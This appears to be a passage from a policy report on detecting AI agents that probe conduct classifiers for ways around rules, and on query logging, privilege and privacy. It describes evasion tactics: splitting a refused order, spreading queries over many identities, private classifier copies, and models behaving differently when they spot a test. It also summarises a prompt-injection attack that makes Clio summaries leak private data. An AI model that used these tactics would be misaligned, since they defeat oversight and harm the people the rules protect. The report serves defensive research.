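| Fewer questions on doubtful tasks, with no more violations | The agent has learned the rules |
| Fewer questions on doubtful tasks, with more violations | Training has taught the agent to skip useful questions |
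| More questions on every kind of task, with no fewer violations | The agent is asking empty questions |

Small changes in how often an agent consults take many runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75% on doubtful tasks, a developer would need about 1,100 runs at each checkpoint. The Price equation offers a quicker check. A developer can take attempts from the old checkpoint, calculate how much more or less likely the new checkpoint is to produce each one, and see whether attempts with questions became less likely overall. Soubki and colleagues did this for their arithmetic model at every update and compared the estimates with fresh samples every five updates.

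A model might also query the classifier more often when it recognises a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that spotted a conflict between grader and user, treated it as a trap and sided with the user. Developers should therefore make test tasks look like ordinary work and compare the query rates with logs from real use. They should also publish new rates with each model update, because an operator who relies on an old checkpoint's rate to judge missing queries could mistake the effect of new training for evasion.

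## What if queries are spread over many identities or run on private copies?

The methods described so far mostly assume that all of an operator's queries appear in one log under one name. But an operator may run many agents under different identities, which look to the classifier's owner like unrelated users. An operator may also run its own copy of the classifier, and the owner's log then contains none of those queries.

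Suppose one agent asks about the $14,000 order, and another agent of the same operator, under a different name, asks about two orders of $7,000. A detector that compares each agent's questions only with that agent's other questions will miss the connection. If both questions go to a private copy of the classifier, the official log will contain neither. Neither arrangement is suspicious in itself. A retailer may run a separate agent for each branch, and a private copy is faster and doesn't reveal the retailer's suppliers.

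### Many names for one asker

Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) studied networks that protect data by storing it on several computers, a precaution that fails if they are all really the same computer. Douceur showed that unless a trusted authority vouches that each identity belongs to someone different, one party can pose as several, except under conditions that no large network could meet.

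For example, a classifier's owner could make every new identity solve a puzzle that takes a minute of computing. An operator with 500 times the computing power of the smallest honest operator could then pass as 500 operators. Unless the owner tested all identities at once, the operator could reuse its computers for one identity after another and pass as any number of operators.

Letting established identities vouch for new ones fails for a similar reason. If a new identity needs five others to vouch for it, an operator that controls five established identities can vouch for as many more as it likes. A registration fee would also do little, since a fee that a corner shop could afford would not deter a large company.

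Without an authority on identities, the classifier's owner has to recognise a group from its questions.

### Recognising a group by its questions

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how well query monitoring works when someone collects a chatbot's answers through many accounts and trains another model on them. Khilar did not study probing for a way around a rule, which is a different kind of misuse.

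Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and treated each anonymised internet address as an account. Khilar developed the detectors on about a million messages from 56 weeks, then froze them and ran them once on 17 later weeks. The weekly traffic included 50 colluding accounts that Khilar had added. Together they sent about 1,640 questions a week, but each sent about as many as a typical honest account, so none stood out by volume.

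The monitor summarises the topics each account asks about and compares them with traffic from the previous four weeks. It then looks for a group of accounts that have moved together away from the usual topics. If the group is more distinctive than nearly all the groups found in past weeks, the monitor raises an alarm.

| Group of accounts | Share of the 17 weeks in which the detectors flagged it |
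|---|---|
| Colluders asking questions from a maths dataset | 86–100% |
| The same, with ordinary questions making up half | 50–96% for the best detector, 0% for two others |
| Colluders sending real users' questions, weighted towards maths | 4% at most |
| An honest group running a maths test from ten accounts | 87–100% |

The detectors raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks, or roughly one a year. Methods that judged each account separately caught almost none of the simple campaigns in the development weeks, so comparing accounts helps.

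The honest group in the last row is the main problem. The monitor can detect that several accounts have turned to the same topic but not why, so it can't distinguish a customer testing a model before buying it from someone copying it.

Khilar's central idea explains this result. Honest users also act together, as when students get the same homework or a company's scripts send similar prompts. A colluding group is visible only if it is more distinctive than the most coordinated honest group that week. If honest groups sometimes behave exactly like the colluders, there is a strict limit:

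chance of detection ≤ permitted false alarm rate ÷ chance that such an honest group appears

Suppose that in one week out of ten, a new spending rule makes a group of honest retailers ask the same questions as a group of probing agents. If the classifier's owner accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, no test can detect the probing group more than 10% of the time.

The detection rates in the table also depend on an unrealistically high share of colluders. They made up 14–50% of the accounts in a test window, whereas 50 colluders among 100,000 accounts would be 0.05%. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught them reliably without too many false alarms. One detector caught nearly all the undisguised campaigns at those shares when Khilar set its threshold using the test weeks themselves, but a provider can't do that in advance.

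Detecting rule probing would probably be harder still. Many honest agents run on the same model with similar instructions, so their questions may be more alike than those of human chatbot users. Khilar shows that even a slightly distinctive group becomes detectable if the provider watches for long enough, but this may not help much when an agent can get its answer in three or four questions.

A prober may also lose less by hiding. In Khilar's main test of what the copiers gained, campaigns that escaped every detector lost at least 58% of the benefit, because they used many questions on topics that taught the new model nothing. A prober needs only one useful verdict. The study's nearest comparison is with models that already had the skill and had to learn only the answer format. For those models, disguised questions worked as well as open ones.

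A provider could also test a suspected group by slowing it down at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work. It also flagged honest teams with backup accounts in 82–98% of runs, and the test would disrupt legitimate work.

The study is by one independent researcher, and an internet address is a poor substitute for an account because people in an office may share one. But Khilar recorded 184 predictions before running the experiments and published the 74 that failed, which makes the results more credible. The most useful result for a classifier's owner may be that the method could find 96–100% of a colluding group when 30% of its members were already known. That test assumed that the provider knew the group's size, but it still suggests that a little identity information could make query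 logs much more useful.

### What malware authors did

Antivirus scanning provides a longer record of how people behave when a checking service keeps what they submit. Malware authors can use a public scanner to find out whether security software will catch a new program, but each test leaves a copy of the program with the people trying to stop it.

In *Needles in a Haystack*, Graziano, Canali and colleagues (2015) searched 32 million submissions to Anubis, a public service that ran suspicious files in isolation and reported what they did. They removed bulk submissions and files that others had already seen, then grouped very similar files that arrived within a week of each other. A model trained on 157 hand-labelled groups flagged 3,038 groups in which an author seemed to be testing successive versions of a file.

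One group contained three versions submitted within 15 minutes. In the second, the author added a check that shut the program down if it was running inside Anubis. The third changed only that check. Even without a confession, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for this sequence.

The records also gave defenders time, because antivirus software found 228 files from the flagged groups on people's computers an average of 135 days after the files were submitted to Anubis. About half of the flagged groups contained files that antivirus software recognised as malicious, and many of the others consisted of small programs for gathering information about Anubis itself. The researchers checked another 20 flagged groups by hand and found no mistakes, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of 10%.

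In one case, researchers linked submissions from two internet addresses because the last program contained a complete copy of an earlier one. The earlier programs in that group shared 169 of their 172 functions on average, which is good evidence of a common author. Classifier queries rarely offer such a strong link. Two unrelated retailers, for example, could easily ask the same question about a $10,000 limit.

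Graziano and colleagues expected some malware authors to respond to their research by moving to private checkers. Such services already existed. Scan4You ran from at least 2009 and had thousands of users at its height, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. Legitimate scanners tell users that they share files with antivirus companies, but Scan4You promised not to share them. One customer used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million card numbers.

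Scan4You was less private than its users thought. It stopped reports about their files from reaching antivirus companies, but it also checked the reputation of web addresses, and some of those checks went to the security company Trend Micro. According to Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted*, malware authors usually checked their addresses just before an attack, so the company could often block those addresses in time.

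A private conduct classifier could have the same weakness. An operator can copy a written rule, but it may still need to query the official classifier about a jury's latest decision or a recent change to the limit. Graziano and colleagues likewise note that malware writers still have to interact with the real sandbox if they want their malware to evade it.

Closing Scan4You seems to have changed its users' behaviour without ending private scanning. Trend Micro saw no significant growth at the main surviving rival and concluded that most users had stopped using publicly available services of this kind. But the company could see only the checks that reached its own servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports that in May 2025 authorities seized four more websites whose services included private scanning.

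The Scan4You precedent suggests that the people with the most to hide will be among the first to leave a classifier that logs their questions. It doesn't suggest that private classifiers should be illegal. A jury convicted the man who ran Scan4You of conspiracy and of aiding computer intrusions, and his service helped people who later did enormous damage. An operator that checks a purchasing rule in private, by contrast, may just want to obey it.

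### Adding evidence about the asker

A detector can do better if it also has information about who is asking. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that the security company CrowdStrike uses to find people misusing its product. Some take over a customer's account and switch off its protection, while others use the product to test whether an attack would get past it.

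The system combines risky actions on the platform with data about the user's browser, IP address, company and any open security investigations. It looks for unusual combinations, then gives more weight to the ones investigators consider dangerous.

The system caught 39% of 28 known cases of abuse, compared with 4% for the company's older rules. Drew and colleagues tuned the system on the same cases, so the 39% is probably too high. The five-month live trial is better evidence. Investigators confirmed abuse in 23 of the 173 alerts they reviewed from the new system (13.3%) and in 71 of 1,925 from the old rules (3.7%).

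Even with all this information, about 87% of the new system's alerts were wrong. An operator of a conduct classifier might do worse, because an agent doesn't have the settled habits that make an unfamiliar browser suspicious. The operator would need a more deliberate way to identify agents.

### Tying agents to a responsible party

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose that agents register with a third party, which would give each one a pseudonymous identifier tied to a legally responsible person or company. Like a license plate, the identifier would mean little by itself, but the registry could trace it to the owner if the agent caused harm. Businesses could ignore the identifier in small transactions and ask for more information in risky ones. The registry would also have to track agents that operators copy or merge, including some that exist for only 20 milliseconds.

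A classifier can detect probing more easily if it can tell that two agents have the same operator. If an operator registers 1,000 agents and each receives an unrelated identifier, the registry can trace every one of them after an incident, but the classifier can't tell that they are related. The registry could instead give the classifier a single code for all of one operator's agents, without revealing the operator's name. The classifier could then connect the $14,000 query with the later one about two smaller orders, though the operator would lose some privacy.

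Identifiers could also link sub-agents to the agent that created them, which an internet address can't do reliably. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that creates sub-agents and divides a harmful task among them. They also warn that someone could steal an identifier, and the log would then point to the wrong operator.

A registry may only move the Sybil problem to companies, because one person can own many of them. It would still make false identities more expensive, and company records might help an investigator connect them.

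Registration also needs enforcement. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes making businesses that deal with an agent legally responsible for checking its registration. If a regulator revoked the registration, the agent would quickly lose most of its economic value.

This gives regulators leverage over agents that need to buy from suppliers or move money, but much less over a private classifier, which doesn't need to deal with outside businesses. In a related proposal to register advanced AI models, Hadfield leaves open whether the duty to check should apply when a company downloads a model and runs it internally.

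### Checking the verdict when the agent acts

An agent can consult a private copy without being observed, but it still has to place its order with a supplier. A rule could therefore require each order to carry a verdict digitally signed by the official classifier. Anyone could check the signature, but only the official classifier could produce it. The signature would cover the exact plan, the owner's code, the version of the rule and an expiry time. Before accepting the order, the supplier or payment system would check the signature and compare the order with the plan, and it would reject a "permitted" verdict from a private copy.

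No published work appears to have tested signed verdicts for this purpose. The closest proposal, from Chan and colleagues, is for certificates that describe an agent, such as its tools or level of autonomy. Businesses could check these certificates, and the issuer could revoke them. But a certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues cite a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without making the checks it claimed, and a study that found its certified sites less trustworthy than others. Likewise, a signature would prove where a verdict came from but not that it was correct.

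Signed verdicts would also make consulting the classifier much more like a required check, so a query would no longer be a sign of doubt. The agent could also try several versions on a private copy and send the official classifier only the one it expected to pass.

The table below shows what different records would contain if an operator's agents learned that a $14,000 order was forbidden and then bought the same goods in two $7,000 orders.

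| How the agents asked | Query log without owner codes | Query log with owner codes | Purchase records with the payer's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent asked about both plans | The refusal and the split | The refusal and the split | Two orders |
| Two agents asked under different names | Two apparently unrelated questions | The refusal and the split | Two orders |
| A private copy answered everything | Nothing | Nothing | Two orders |
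| A private copy refused the first plan, and the official classifier signed the second | One permitted question | One permitted question | Two orders |

The purchase records contain both orders in every case, because the agents have to buy the goods from real suppliers even if they query a private copy of the classifier. Purchases are also harder to spread over false names, because banks already have to identify their customers. Investigators will therefore usually have better evidence of who paid for an order than of who asked about it.

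If the rule limits an owner's total purchases from one supplier in a day, purchase records may be enough to enforce it, even when the queries are missing. But investigators would need other evidence to show that the agent knew about the limit before it split the order.

### Private study of public rules

With all these defences, collecting evidence conflicts with making rules predictable. People should be able to work out what a public rule allows without asking the authority that enforces it. They read the tax code, compare examples and talk to advisers, and none of this is a sign that they mean to cheat.

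Model Specification Institutions, the bodies proposed to run shared classifiers, would make such study easier. An operator could use their rules and example cases to build a private classifier, and a developer could use them to train an agent that rarely needs to query a classifier. Both uses would help agents follow the rules and leave fewer queries in the official log.

Missing queries are therefore weak evidence wherever private copies are common. In the earlier example, an agent asked about none of five doubtful purchases, and the chance that it was avoiding unwelcome verdicts was 65%, assuming it skipped each question independently. If one operator in five, honest or not, uses a private copy for every question, that chance falls to about 0.3%, because an honest operator with a private copy is a much more likely explanation than an honest agent that happened to skip all five questions.

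An institution could get more queries sent to its own classifier by keeping the rule's details secret and publishing only verdicts. But honest agents would then have to try several versions of a plan to find the limit, so their queries would look more like probing. Operators could also train their own copy on the verdicts they received.

It makes more sense to publish the rule and keep parts of the detector secret. Tax authorities similarly publish the tax code but not their exact methods for choosing whom to audit. Drew and colleagues also withheld some details of their system so that attackers could not use them to avoid detection.

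## Should a consultation be as confidential as legal advice?

An operator can ask a lawyer whether a plan is legal, and attorney-client privilege usually keeps that conversation out of court. If an agent's questions to a classifier had the same protection, operators would have less reason to stop the agent from consulting it, but the query log would lose most of its value as evidence.

### How the privilege works

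In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, provided they intend to keep them confidential and do so. It protects the conversation but not the underlying facts. A manager who asks a lawyer about two $7,000 orders can refuse to reveal what they discussed, but the invoices are still evidence.

The Supreme Court explained the reasons for the privilege in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). The drug company Upjohn had learned that a foreign subsidiary had paid government officials to win business, and its lawyers sent questionnaires to managers abroad. The Internal Revenue Service demanded the answers. A lower court would have protected only what senior decision-makers told the lawyers. The Supreme Court extended the protection to other employees, who often have the facts a lawyer needs. It reasoned that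 confidentiality encourages "full and frank communication", which lets lawyers help their clients obey the law. When the government argued that companies afraid of liability would consult lawyers anyway, the Court answered that their internal investigations would be less thorough without the privilege.

Attorney-client privilege covers what a client tells a lawyer about a past crime or fraud, but not advice the client seeks in order to commit a new one. It is hard to prove that this crime-fraud exception applies, because the best evidence of why the client asked is often the conversation itself.

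*United States v. Zolin* (1989) dealt with that problem. The IRS was investigating the tax returns of L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, and wanted recordings that the church said were privileged. The Supreme Court held that a judge may examine disputed communications in private. The party seeking them must first present facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe, in good faith, that the examination may reveal evidence that the exception applies. Those facts can come from any lawfully obtained evidence that no court has found to be privileged. The Court did not decide how much proof is then needed to lift the privilege.

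Clients can also lose the privilege by relying on the advice as a defense. A defendant who tells a jury that a lawyer approved the plan generally has to disclose the related communications. Otherwise the defendant could produce the lawyer's approval and hide any earlier warnings.

### Does confidentiality mainly help the guilty?

In *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827), the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that innocent people have nothing to fear from their lawyers' testimony, so abolishing lawyer-client privilege would only make it harder for guilty people to prepare a false defence.

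The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore replied that in many civil disputes each side is partly right, so people do not divide neatly into innocent and guilty. Someone with a good claim and one embarrassing fact might never consult a lawyer who could be made to reveal it. Another reply is that courts would gain little evidence by abolishing the privilege, because clients would stop saying incriminating things to their lawyers.

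Bentham's objection is weaker for questions about future acts, since the asker has not yet done wrong and may be trying to avoid doing so. But the reply about lost evidence is also weaker for agents. A client who fears disclosure can withhold a fact, while an agent may keep describing its plans in full unless the operator changes its settings. An open log would therefore yield evidence about operators that leave consultation turned on.

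Surveys give the privilege some support. For *Rethinking Confidentiality*, Fred Zacharias (1989) surveyed lawyers and clients in one New York county. Some clients said they had told their lawyers things they would otherwise have withheld. Many clients also misunderstood the rules, and a promise of confidentiality with limited exceptions seemed to deter far fewer clients from confiding in their lawyers than no promise at all. Vincent Alexander (1989) interviewed corporate lawyers and executives for *The Corporate Attorney-Client Privilege* and found that most thought the privilege encouraged candour.

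These people were reporting or predicting their own behaviour, and lawyers have a stake in the privilege. The finding about limited exceptions is the most useful for query logs, because it suggests that operators might tolerate a log that investigators could open in a few well-defined cases.

### When confidential advice prevents harm

In *Legal Advice about Contemplated Acts* (1988), the economist Steven Shavell analysed the advice people seek before they act. People pay for such advice because it may change what they do. Whether society also benefits depends on how well the sanctions they face match the harm they would cause. Confidentiality matters only if disclosing the advice would increase the client's expected sanctions. In that case, confidentiality leads more people to seek advice, which is good if the advice steers them away from harmful acts and bad if it helps them escape sanctions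 for those acts.

The earlier model of an operator's decision to ask can show both effects. The plan is worth $20,000, and an operator that carries out a forbidden plan expects a $150,000 sanction. Assume that a forbidden plan also does $150,000 of harm and that this plan has a 40% chance of being forbidden.

| Confidential advice | What the operator does | Value to the operator | Value to society, including the operator |
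|---|---|---|---|
| None | Drops the plan | $0 | $0 |
| An accurate verdict | Acts only if the plan is permitted | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| A way to cut the expected sanction to $10,000 | Acts whether or not the plan is permitted | $16,000 | −$40,000 |

The operator would pay more for the harmful advice than for the useful kind. A rule that made all advice confidential would encourage both.

A single verdict from a conduct classifier is useful advice, because it tells the agent only whether a plan is allowed. But an agent that probes the classifier repeatedly can collect verdicts that together amount to harmful advice. A lawyer who realises that a client is planning a fraud must refuse to help, whereas a classifier that judges each query separately will keep answering. The case for confidentiality is therefore weaker than it is for legal advice, unless something else limits probing.

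### The 2026 rulings on AI chats

Bradley Heppner, former chairman of the financial company GWG Holdings, used Claude to prepare reports outlining his possible defence after he received a grand jury subpoena and learned he was a target of the investigation. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

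In *United States v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff held that prosecutors could read Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and that alone defeated the claim of privilege. Rakoff also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' data and disclose it to third parties, including regulators. Whether Heppner had sought legal advice was a closer question, but he had not used Claude at his lawyers' direction, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Sharing the documents with his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

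The reasoning about confidentiality is the most doubtful part. The National Association of Attorneys General reports that commentators worry it could also affect search engines and cloud services. But the privilege claim would have failed even without this reasoning.

Heppner also claimed work-product protection, a separate doctrine that covers material prepared for a lawsuit. The material doesn't have to be a conversation with a lawyer, and it usually stays protected when shared with an outsider who is not an opponent. The protection is weaker, though, and a court can sometimes order disclosure when the other side badly needs the material. Rakoff rejected this claim too, because Heppner's lawyers had not directed the work and the documents did not reflect their strategy.

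Courts in three civil cases have protected AI chats as work product. In *Sohyon Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (2026), an employment case, the plaintiff represented herself, and the defendants demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied the request mainly because it came too late, but added that the work-product doctrine would also protect the material. He reasoned that using ChatGPT did not waive the protection, because AI programs are "tools, not persons" and using one is unlikely to put the material in an opponent's hands.

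Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell agreed in *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), another employment case with an unrepresented plaintiff. She compared chatbots to email, which also passes through other companies' systems without users losing all expectation of privacy. The plaintiff still had to name the AI tool he had used with confidential material, so that the defendant could find out whether the material was at risk.

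The third case, Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital, is harder to reconcile with Heppner's. Kris Tate had used ChatGPT to think through a business dispute. Schwegmann and Barnes (2026), in *What the Feds Took, Texas May Protect*, report that Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court reviewed the chats privately, page by page, and protected most of them. Tate had to disclose the tool and any discovery material he had given it. *Heppner and Gilbarco*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, attributes the different outcomes of the first two cases to their facts, because Warner represented herself while Heppner had lawyers but didn't consult them about using Claude. That explanation doesn't cover Tate, who was not acting as his own lawyer. Schwegmann and Barnes note that the Texas and federal rules use nearly the same words, so the rulings differ mostly because the judges interpreted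 those words differently.

Another law firm, Foley & Lardner, says Rakoff held in Heppner that sharing material with an AI tool waives work-product protection. Rakoff did not decide that question, because he found there was no such protection to waive.

No appeals court appears to have ruled on the issue yet, and the Texas ruling is not final. A jury convicted Heppner in May 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503* (2025). The court postponed his October sentencing without setting a new date, and he reportedly plans to appeal (Kelly, 2026, *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*).

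Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a more recent ruling about an expert witness whose team had used AI prompts to choose the documents she reviewed. The judge treated the prompts as part of the basis for her opinions, and nobody had kept a complete record of them. An operator that cites a classifier's output in its defence should likewise expect to hand over the queries behind it.

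### Would a consultation qualify?

Probably neither ground justifies making a consultation as confidential as legal advice. The three favourable rulings protect preparation for a lawsuit, and an agent asking about a routine purchase isn't preparing for one. The privilege claim would face Rakoff's first objection, that the adviser is not a lawyer.

An operator might have a stronger claim to confidentiality if its lawyers set up a private classifier and directed the agent to use it. Rakoff wrote that Claude might arguably have functioned as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it. The attorneys general's association considers it unresolved how courts would treat a business AI system with strong data protection when a lawyer directs its use. Upjohn could also support the claim, because it protects communications from employees well below senior management. But these cases all involved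 people's communications, and a court might regard thousands of automated purchasing queries as ordinary business no matter who set up the system.

Legislators could create a new privilege. Arizona's *House Bill 2410* (2026) would have protected a person's communication with an AI whenever the same request to a human professional would be privileged. Its sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, argued that to get good advice, people need to be able to discuss what they may have done wrong (News From The States). The bill passed the House 53 to 4 (Arizona State Senate, *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410*, 2026), but a Senate committee then held it, and it died in June (BillTrack50, 2026).

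The law professor Ira Robbins considers any AI privilege premature and unworkable for now. Existing privileges rest partly on professionals' duties to their clients, and a chatbot owes no such duties. This objection is serious but not decisive, because legislators could impose duties on the company that runs the system. Congress has extended a limited privilege to some tax advisers who aren't lawyers, though it doesn't apply in criminal cases.

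Even the Arizona bill might not have covered a shared classifier. If a public institution runs the classifier, the closest human equivalent to querying it is asking an official at a regulator, which is not privileged.

### A lawyer's opinion or an official ruling

A taxpayer who is unsure about a transaction can ask a lawyer or request a letter ruling from the IRS. The choice affects both the answer and what happens to the question.

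| | Taxpayer's own lawyer | IRS letter ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the plan | The lawyer | The tax authority |
| Value of a favourable answer | It may help to show good faith | It generally binds the IRS if the facts match the request |
| Record after an unfavourable answer | It normally stays confidential | The IRS keeps it, even if the taxpayer withdraws the request |

A taxpayer who asks the IRS for a ruling may withdraw the request at any time before the agency signs the ruling. But the IRS keeps the papers and usually the fee, and the officials who examine returns generally still hear about the request, which is part of why few taxpayers request rulings.

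Suppose the purchasing agent asks the classifier about the $14,000 order, is refused and drops the plan. If the classifier were treated like the operator's lawyer, nobody outside would learn about the question. If it were treated like the IRS, its owner would keep a record of the question and could warn the operator's auditor. If the agent later split the order, the auditor would then know to look for the split, but without the warning would have to find it from the invoices.

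A lawyer's client gets confidentiality but no binding answer, while a taxpayer who consults the IRS gives up confidentiality but can get a binding answer. An operator that uses a classifier with an open log could get neither, because its questions would be exposed and the "permitted" verdicts might not bind anyone. An institution that wants to keep the log open should therefore make its verdicts binding when the agent has fully described the plan. It should also be reluctant to copy the IRS's practice of warning examiners, because an agent that drops a forbidden plan has used the classifier as intended.

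### Sealing the log

One compromise is to keep every query but let nobody read the log until there is independent evidence of a violation. No conduct classifier is known to work this way, but courts already use similar steps. Prosecutors in Heppner's case agreed to set the Claude documents aside unread until the judge had ruled. Under Zolin, a judge needs some evidence before looking at disputed communications, and Dorfman released only the pages of Tate's chats that did not qualify for protection.

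For the purchasing agent, the independent evidence might be payment records that show two $7,000 orders from one supplier on the same day. An auditor would take these records to a reviewer who works for neither the operator nor the enforcer. The reviewer would read the queries about those orders and release them only if they were relevant to the suspected violation. This test would be stricter than Zolin's, because the evidence needed to start the review would have to come from outside the log. It would also need to cover more than crimes and fraud, since breaking a company's spending limit may be neither.

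The effect on false alarms could be large. Suppose 1,000 of a million sessions are evasive, and the earlier detector flags 90% of evasive sessions and 1% of honest ones. Suppose also that outside evidence turns up in half of the evasive sessions and 1% of the honest ones, independently of what the log contains.

| | Open log | Sealed log |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions whose queries someone examines | 1,000,000 | 10,490 |
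| Evasive sessions flagged | 900 | 450 |
| Honest sessions flagged | 9,990 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 82% |

If each flag led to a $700,000 investigation, an honest operator's expected cost would fall from $7,000 per session to $70, and the operator would have little reason to stop its agent from asking. An evasive operator would still expect to lose $315,000.

That independence is doubtful, because an honest order split between two warehouses would look suspicious in both the invoices and the log. If the detector flagged 30% of the honest sessions picked out by the outside evidence, only 13% of its flags would be correct, so the reviewer would still need to check for an innocent explanation.

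Sealing the log would also hide half of the evasive sessions in this example. Missing probing that never leads to a forbidden act is a small loss, because nobody has yet broken the rule. Missing violations that leave few other records, such as an agent quietly copying confidential data, is a bigger loss. A gate suits those actions better than a sealed log.

The operator should be able to disclose the log to defend itself, but on the same terms as a client who relies on a lawyer's advice. If the operator cites the "permitted" verdict on the two $7,000 orders, it should also have to disclose the refusal of the $14,000 order.

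A promise by the classifier's owner would not keep the log sealed, because a court could still order the owner to hand it over. Legislators would have to protect the log by statute. They would also have to say in advance what evidence is needed to open it since, as the Supreme Court warned in Upjohn, an uncertain privilege is little better than none.

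## Can logs be analysed without exposing operators and users?

A law that sealed the query log would control who may read it, but someone would still have to store the queries, and the classifier's owner would still want to learn from them. Several techniques let an owner study a log without anyone reading individual entries. They can show fairly well what operators ask about in general, but it is much harder to use them to show that one operator was looking for a way around a rule, because they are meant to hide what any one operator did.

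### What consultations reveal

An agent has to describe an action to ask whether it is allowed, so its queries contain information that the operator would share with few outsiders. For example, a hiring agent might ask whether it may reject a named applicant who has mentioned an illness, which exposes both the applicant's health and the operator's plan. An agent working for a company that is preparing a takeover might ask whether it may contact the other firm's customers before the announcement, and a stock trader who read that query could profit from it.

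A competitor or a claimant's lawyer could also learn from the logged queries which legal rules the operator was unsure about and how close it came to breaking them.

Removing names protects people better than it protects companies. In April 2026, OpenAI released a small model that masks personal data in text. A classifier's owner could run every query through a model like this before storing it. But a query about $14,000 of shelving for a new shop in a small town may identify the retailer even without names. Masking the supplier and site would also remove the details that connect the $14,000 order to the two orders of $7,000.

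### Who keeps such records now

The nearest thing to a shared query log today is an AI company's stored conversations. Many business customers have had zero data retention, which means the company keeps neither their prompts nor the model's answers. Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its example is an attacker who probes a model's safeguards, rather than a spending limit, by resubmitting a prompt with small changes until one version gets through.

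By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged one. A tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

Many customers still objected, especially in regulated industries. In September, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the company was backing away from the rule. But according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention was still the default in November, and eligible customers could use the Fable models without retention only temporarily, while they waited for a new monitoring system.

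Keeping logs for thirty days may be too short to investigate intent. If an auditor reviews purchases at the end of each quarter, the queries behind about two-thirds of those purchases will already have been deleted.

Anthropic keeps some other records much longer. For consumer plans, *How long do you store my data?* allows up to two years for flagged chats and up to seven years for the scores Anthropic's safety systems gave them. Once a chat is deleted, its score is poor evidence because nobody can check whether the system was right. The owner of a conduct classifier would create the same problem by deleting queries but keeping verdicts.

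The EU's AI Act will require systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. The companies that supply and use these systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses like hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties would probably cover a hiring agent, though probably not one that orders cleaning supplies, and the hiring agent's classifier queries might count as events that it has to log.

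A company's promises about retention also don't bind a court. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and for several months in 2025 the court made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, and the court restricted who could read the conversations, but the users who wrote them were not parties to the case.

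### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to learn how people use Claude without having employees read their chats. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe its main steps:

1. **Extract.** A small language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out personal details.
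2. **Cluster.** An encoder turns each description into a list of numbers, and a standard algorithm groups similar ones.
3. **Drop small clusters.** Clio discards groups with too few conversations or users, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
4. **Summarise.** A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
5. **Audit.** Another model grades the privacy of each summary from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score below 3.

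If an institution ran Clio on its query log, it might learn that several hundred queries were about whether a spending limit covers split orders. It could then clarify the rule without knowing who had asked.

Each step in Clio relies on a model following its instructions or on a rule of thumb, so nobody can prove a limit on how much the summaries might reveal. Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make the summaries reveal a chosen person's secret. Their attacker knows a few facts about the target, such as age, gender and a symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease. The attacker submits chats that resemble the target's, but one fewer than Clio needs to publish a summary of the cluster. If the target's chat joins them, the cluster is large enough. Instructions hidden in the attacker's chats then lead the models to include the disease in the summary.

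The researchers ran this attack on their own copies of Clio, where they mixed 100 invented medical chats, the targets, with real chats. In the cautious version, the attacker guesses only when a summary clearly matches the target, and nearly all of these guesses were right.

| Models in the copy of Clio | Symptoms the attacker knew | Other chats | Targets for which the attacker made a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
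| Qwen | 1 | 1,000 | 65% |
| Claude | 1 | 1,000 | 17% |
| Claude | 5 | 1,000 | 26% |
| Claude | 5 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Claude | 5 | 100,000 | 2% |

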